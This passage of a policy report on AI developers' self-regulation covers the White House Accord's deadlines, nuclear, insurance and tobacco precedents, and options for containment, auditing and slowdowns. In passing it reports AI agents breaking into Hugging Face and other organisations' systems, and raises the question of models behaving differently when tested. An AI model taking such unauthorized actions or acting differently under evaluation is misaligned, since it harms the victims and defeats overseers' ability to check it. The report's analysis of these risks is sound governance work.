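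On 3 December the companies met members of the task force and agreed on dates. CNA lists most of them, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, quotes the White House statement on technical controls more fully:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor |
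| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the technical controls have no common deadline, and by the end of December a company only has to announce when it will introduce them. The companies and the government also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American news site Semafor. The White House has named cybersecurity and biosecurity as two of these areas.

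The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so at first the auditor may have little to audit against. The hiring deadline also falls before the planned Standards Authority is likely to be certifying anyone. Companies might still choose well, but for now each one chooses and pays its own auditor.

A company that misses a deadline faces no obvious penalty. The Accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies. Missing a voluntary deadline isn't necessarily wrongdoing, though a company that publicly claimed to have an auditor when it had none might be accused of deceiving its customers. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures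 will become law. The task force's 120-day term began on 15 October and will end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline, unless Trump extends it.

The four joint arrangements do as follows on the tests:

| Test | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | Standards Authority, as planned | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cost members something? | A little | Possibly a lot, but each company sets its own thresholds | Probably, if testing delays a release | Staff and audits, but no duty to hold back a model |
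| Does someone check? | No public check | Mostly the companies themselves | Auditors certified by the authority | An auditor whom each company chooses |
| Does a breach have a consequence? | None announced | Criticism | Not announced | None stated |
| Does the hazard fall? | Unknown | Unknown | Not yet operating | Too early to tell |

As written, the Accord has the best checks of any arrangement now in force. It is only partly self-regulation, because the White House brought the companies together and helps set the timetable.

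### How Meta and Nvidia could sign

Two companies whose leaders don't share Amodei's fear of extinction have accepted the same controls and audits as Anthropic. They could do so without taking a view on extinction because the Accord deals with models that hack, help make weapons or get into systems without authorization. After the July incident, no company could plausibly claim that none of these dangers was real.

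The hypothetical makers of paint stripper could reach the same kind of agreement. They could all support a rule that workshops must have a fan, even if half of them think the vapour can kill and the rest think it only causes headaches.

Each signatory may also have joined the Accord for reasons unrelated to any hazard. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Nvidia earns nearly all its money from chips, so audits of the models it trains are a small expense. It also needs the government's permission to export its best chips, which gives Huang a strong reason to stand beside the president. Meta and Nvidia may still honor what they signed, but their signatures are poor evidence of what their leaders believe.

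The Accord is also not a case of firms regulating a hazard they deny. Nvidia disputes the risk of extinction but has accepted controls on different hazards, hacking and biological threats, although a large enough biological attack would itself be a catastrophe. At the December meeting, the companies also played down one danger, repeating the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, the codes that protect data, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

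The disagreement about extinction will matter more when the companies decide how strict the controls should be. A fan that prevents headaches may be too weak to prevent deaths, and a firm that has never believed anyone would die won't want to pay for a stronger one. Similarly, a company that worries mainly about hacking might be satisfied with a record of every outside system a model connects to. A company that fears losing control of its models would also want to know whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and might refuse to release one if it couldn't tell.

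Each company sets its own minimum standards, due on 31 January, so the six companies can meet that deadline with different levels of caution. A common standard would require Meta and Nvidia to accept precautions against a danger their leaders doubt, or Anthropic to accept weaker precautions than it thinks necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could avoid that compromise by writing stricter rules in their own Standards Authority, but those rules would bind only the companies that chose to join.

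## How far do these precedents apply to AI developers?

Some people want AI developers to police one another as nuclear operators do, while others say the developers already behave like cigarette companies. Each comparison is partly right. The nuclear comparison fits better when a rule changes how developers test and contain their models, and the tobacco comparison fits better when a rule changes how soon they can sell new ones.

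### The case for the nuclear model

Simpson and colleagues examined aviation and nuclear power because in both industries groups of firms helped make a dangerous technology safer. They used incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments to draw eight lessons, four from each industry. They made five recommendations to industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They think voluntary schemes can help govern advanced AI because such schemes use the developers' own expertise and resources. The Frontier Model Forum has also pointed to aviation and nuclear energy as models for sharing information about dangers.

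Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, made a similar case in October 2026 in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He describes the largest AI companies as "hostages of one another", because a reckless company can push its rivals to follow and ruin the reputation of them all. He suggests that developers evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information, agree on limits for certain capabilities and give independent auditors the power to check. The state would enforce the rules from the background. He says private coordination, including peer review, succeeds only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority.

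He also thinks an AI catastrophe would be less "existential" than a nuclear one. So a person can favour the nuclear model without sharing Dario Amodei's fear of extinction.

David Victor, a professor at the University of California San Diego who sits on INPO's advisory board, describes two jobs of regulation in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). One is to learn about new risks and help firms avoid them, which INPO does. The other is to impose binding rules and punish firms that break them. Victor thinks the heads of AI companies who ask for regulation mostly have the first job in mind. But INPO's private pressure on Peach Bottom achieved little until the government shut the plant.

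### Could insurers do the job?

A utility that left INPO could lose its insurance, and Trout argues that insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers. Insurance can also make companies more careless because they bear less of their own losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more and refusing to cover the worst, but critics have documented some that underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged superficial compliance.

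Trout concludes that insurance could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but is unlikely to achieve its full potential unless lawmakers design it carefully:

1. The law should require developers to buy the insurance.
2. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual like the nuclear operators' own, should cover the few largest developers.
3. It should cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent small accidents and faults that hurt their own customers.
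4. A developer shouldn't be able to meet the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it alone owns.

He also thinks the scheme would work best if the law assigned liability for an accident without anyone having to prove fault.

Insurance could suit an industry whose firms disagree about its hazard, because a firm has to pay the same premium whether or not it believes the hazard is real. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium is $200 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk would lower the premium by $100 million. If the safeguard costs $60 million a year, the developer saves $40 million a year by adopting it, even if its chief executive doesn't believe in the danger.

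But if the insurer put the chance at 0.1%, the safeguard would lower the premium by only $10 million, and the developer wouldn't buy it. Nuclear insurers can consult INPO's grades and decades of operating records, but insurers of AI developers have no comparable record of serious accidents and would have to rely heavily on judgment to set premiums. Insurance also can't cover extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the payment.

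Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could gain from an insurance mandate, though he says it didn't fund his research. Companies that doubt the hazard would have a reason to lobby against the mandate. Insurance could make these companies take precautions, but lawmakers would first have to take the danger seriously enough to require it.

### Would one developer's accident hurt the others?

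Nuclear operators could see in 1979 that they shared a reputation. Bhardwaj reports that American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, although only one plant, Three Mile Island, had melted down. Trout expects that an "AI Three Mile Island" would similarly damage the whole AI industry's reputation.

However, AI developers compete for the same customers, and most utilities did not. If one company's agents shut down a hospital's computers, other hospitals might stop using AI agents, or they might switch to a rival's agents, and the rival would gain from the accident. A small incident is more likely to move customers between companies, while a disaster could bring laws that restrict every developer.

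After the break-in at Hugging Face, several rivals of OpenAI called for a slower pace, which suggests they thought the damage could spread. But Victor thinks that probably none of the incidents so far is enough to inspire serious self-regulation. AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson scheme, under which every reactor owner may have to pay for another owner's accident. AI developers are exposed to one another's failures to some extent, but less than nuclear operators are.

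### Can an outsider detect a breach?

Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Brundage (2026) and co-authors from more than 20 organisations warn that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

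The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how far oversight of AI developers is from INPO's inspections of nuclear plants. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, produced a 91-page report. According to a speaker quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI*, they worked unpaid and without all the relevant files. They also relied on $400,000 of AI model credits from OpenAI, the company they were investigating. They still found out a great deal, but they depended on OpenAI's goodwill, which INPO doesn't need from each plant it visits.

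Utilities lend INPO some of their best people. Victor expects AI companies to refuse to do the same, for fear of losing key employees or trade secrets. He proposes instead hiring engineers who worry about AI safety and paying them well enough to stay. Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside each company, but Victor thinks they would not be independent enough. Ramos, in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks who would select them.

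Inspectors also need to know what to measure. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for federal regulation of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave much more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on measurement methods, danger thresholds and the institutions that would assess models.

Some breaches would be easier to find than others. An auditor with access to a company's computers can check whether it cut its test agents off from the internet, but would find it much harder to establish that a model would never misuse a connection if it had one. A slowdown would be difficult to check from outside, because customers can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one.

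### Containment, auditing and lost sales

Some AI safeguards leave a company's sales intact, like repairs to a reactor, while others reduce them, as a limit on cigarette sales would.

Containment means keeping a model within the limits its developer sets, for example by isolating it during tests, recording what it does and protecting its weights from theft. Auditing means letting other people check those measures. Both cost money, but the company can keep selling its existing products. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) makes a related distinction between process rules, such as nutrition labels, which govern how companies develop a product, and substantive rules, such as bans on ingredients, which limit what they may produce. Hiscott thinks process rules are far less burdensome.

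The distinction isn't entirely clear-cut. A company that requires a person to approve everything its agents do contains them better but makes them less useful to customers. An auditor with the power to block a release can also delay it.

Slowing development is more like selling fewer cigarettes, since a developer gives up revenue from the models it would otherwise have released. But a slowdown only postpones those sales, and it could cost a developer much less if its competitors slow down too. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to keep up with the other. If both wait a year, both delay the expense and keep most of their customers, but if only one waits, it may lose customers to the other.

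A joint slowdown in AI development resembles the ban on television advertising, which cigarette companies could accept because it bound their rivals too. Developers that are behind would still have a reason to refuse, because a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage.

An agreement between rivals to delay better products could also break competition law. Khan writes in *Slippery slop* that Amodei has asked for an antitrust exemption so that companies can slow down together. Operators of regional nuclear plants could share safety practices with little antitrust risk. AI developers should likewise find it easier to share containment and auditing practices than to agree on a slowdown.

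### Is there a government behind the pact?

No American agency licenses AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. Victor thinks this may be the biggest obstacle, because the government seems to him to have lost the ability to intervene credibly.

That may be too pessimistic. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that fears about hacking had already pushed the Trump administration to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials who defended deregulation in public admitted in private that they couldn't leave the industry entirely alone. Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, points out that the law on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already applies to AI companies. Several judges have let lawsuits against these companies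 proceed. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, whereas the nuclear regulator could shut Peach Bottom before an accident.

Several proposals would create a stronger backstop. Thomas (2026) proposes a self-regulatory body under federal supervision, modelled on FINRA, and reports that Google proposed the same structure in June. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually favours less regulation, describes how accredited evaluators could test models before release and monitor them afterwards, under a system based on the SEC's supervision of stockbrokers. A supervised body could have public support, since Lawfare reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. But the developers have so far failed to get government supervision for their planned Standards Authority.

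### Could firms outside the pact undo it?

A utility can't easily operate a reactor outside the system of licences and insurance, whereas an AI developer can operate outside an industry pact. According to Lawfare, xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum in April 2026. Developers in China and other countries might also stay out.

Open-weight models are even harder to control, because their makers publish the weights for anyone to download. Skilled users can alter the model and remove its safeguards, and the maker can't recall the copies. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues more generally that no single country can limit AI's capabilities, because researchers have published the knowledge and companies sell the necessary computing power.

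Developers that don't take part are a much greater problem for a slowdown than for containment. If five of ten developers isolate their test agents properly, those five should cause fewer break-ins whatever the others do. But if those five stop building more powerful models, the others can still build them, and customers may switch to the others. A pause by the leading developers might still gain some time if the rest are well behind, but it would also help the rest catch up.

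The nuclear precedent applies fairly well to containment and auditing, although the AI industry has no body with the access to its members that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has, and no regulator like the one that backs INPO. The precedent applies poorly to slowing development.

### The comparison with tobacco

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Regulatory capture means that officials consistently favour the industry they are supposed to regulate. Seven experts discussed news reports every week for ten months, and the researchers combined notes from these discussions with earlier work on other industries. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, paying for research and hiring former officials (the "revolving door"). Two researchers then read each of 100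 news articles about AI regulation and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. They also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify this influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers chose. They drew 25 at random from a collection they had assembled and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

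| What the article reported | Researchers' own collection (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| The argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

The results also depended on judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs. They show that AI companies use some of the tobacco industry's methods. But many industries lobby and hire former officials, so these methods alone don't make AI companies especially like cigarette companies.

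The list of mechanisms also covers both companies that deny a hazard and companies that warn of one. It includes playing down risks, exaggerating what AI can do, and posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. It also includes forming a consortium that sets standards without involving the other people they affect, which could describe the planned Standards Authority. Many of the instances of these mechanisms involved privacy, copyright, labour or competition law, and a company can warn of extinction while denying that it broke any of these laws.

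Hiscott makes a narrower comparison, about who produces the evidence. AI companies do a large share of the research on AI safety and have become more secretive since about 2020. Academics have ties to the industry too. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Such ties reduce the number of experts who are independent of the industry, though they don't prove that any particular finding is wrong.

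Hiscott also quotes S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco while it was concealing evidence about smoking. Green later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Robert Kehoe's defence of leaded gasoline delayed action for decades.

The best argument against the comparison is that some AI companies publish evidence against themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI let outside groups investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Cigarette companies spent decades hiding what their scientists knew. Hiscott accepts that some AI leaders publicise the dangers, but suggests they may want regulators to see them as the only people who can solve the problem. They may have that motive, but it wouldn't make the disclosures false.

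A more serious weakness in this reply is that each company still decides what to disclose. The victims of a break-in can report it themselves, so a company gains little by hiding one for long, but outsiders may never hear about a worrying result from an internal test. Khan points to Meta, which started several self-governance projects around 2018 and, as later trials revealed, was concealing evidence of harm to teenagers. Kehoe's laboratory may be a closer parallel than the cigarette companies' public denials, because outsiders had little data of their own to check its work against.

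### Persuade the sceptics

Developers that disagree about the risk of catastrophe could first try to settle that disagreement. Experiments could clarify some of the facts in dispute, such as whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Shared research on these questions would be useful in any case, and it might bring Nvidia or Meta closer to Anthropic's view.

But people who disagree about a forecast may not change their minds until they see the event. Nuclear operators changed theirs after a reactor partly melted, but AI developers might learn from a similar event too late to prevent the catastrophe. For the same reason, Hiscott argues that governments shouldn't wait for clear proof of harm. Even persuading developers might achieve little, since most large oil companies accepted climate science and still didn't jointly limit their sales.

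### Start a club of the willing

The developers that already agree could begin without the others. Victor recommends starting with the smallest possible group of big companies working in the United States and expanding it later. A few companies control most of the market for the most advanced models, so even a small group could cover much of the risk. The planned Standards Authority would be a group of this kind.

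Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to leaving AI safety to the companies. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) argues for ensuring that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. He and Blair Levin had argued earlier, in Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, for enforceable standards that apply to every company. Without such standards, they expect a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners for profit and the rest of society bears the damage.

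This objection would hold even if the club's members were honest and competent. A club can decide how much risk its members will accept, but the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Ramos likewise argues that companies that profit from AI shouldn't alone decide how much risk a society takes. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls for civil society to have a voice in the rules.

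Government regulators have weaknesses too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI companies could capture a central regulator, as could established groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. Bhardwaj adds that governments don't yet have the technical skill or speed to oversee advanced AI by themselves. A supervised body like the one Thomas proposes would partly answer both objections, because the companies would supply the expertise and the government could reject their rules.

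### Agree on controls for different reasons

A third possibility is for companies to leave the argument about extinction unresolved and adopt controls that each wants for its own reasons, roughly as the signatories of the White House Accord did. Containment and auditing suit this approach best because companies can use them against both ordinary hacking and a catastrophe.

The companies may choose only controls they find easy to accept. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), Wheeler objects that the Accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the industry's legislative proposals, and says industry leaders welcome regulation as long as they have designed it.

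Different motives could also make the agreement fragile. If Nvidia no longer needed the government's permission to export its best chips, for example, it would have less reason to keep paying for audits. This approach is unlikely to produce a joint slowdown, because a company that doubts the danger would need some other reason to give up its next model.
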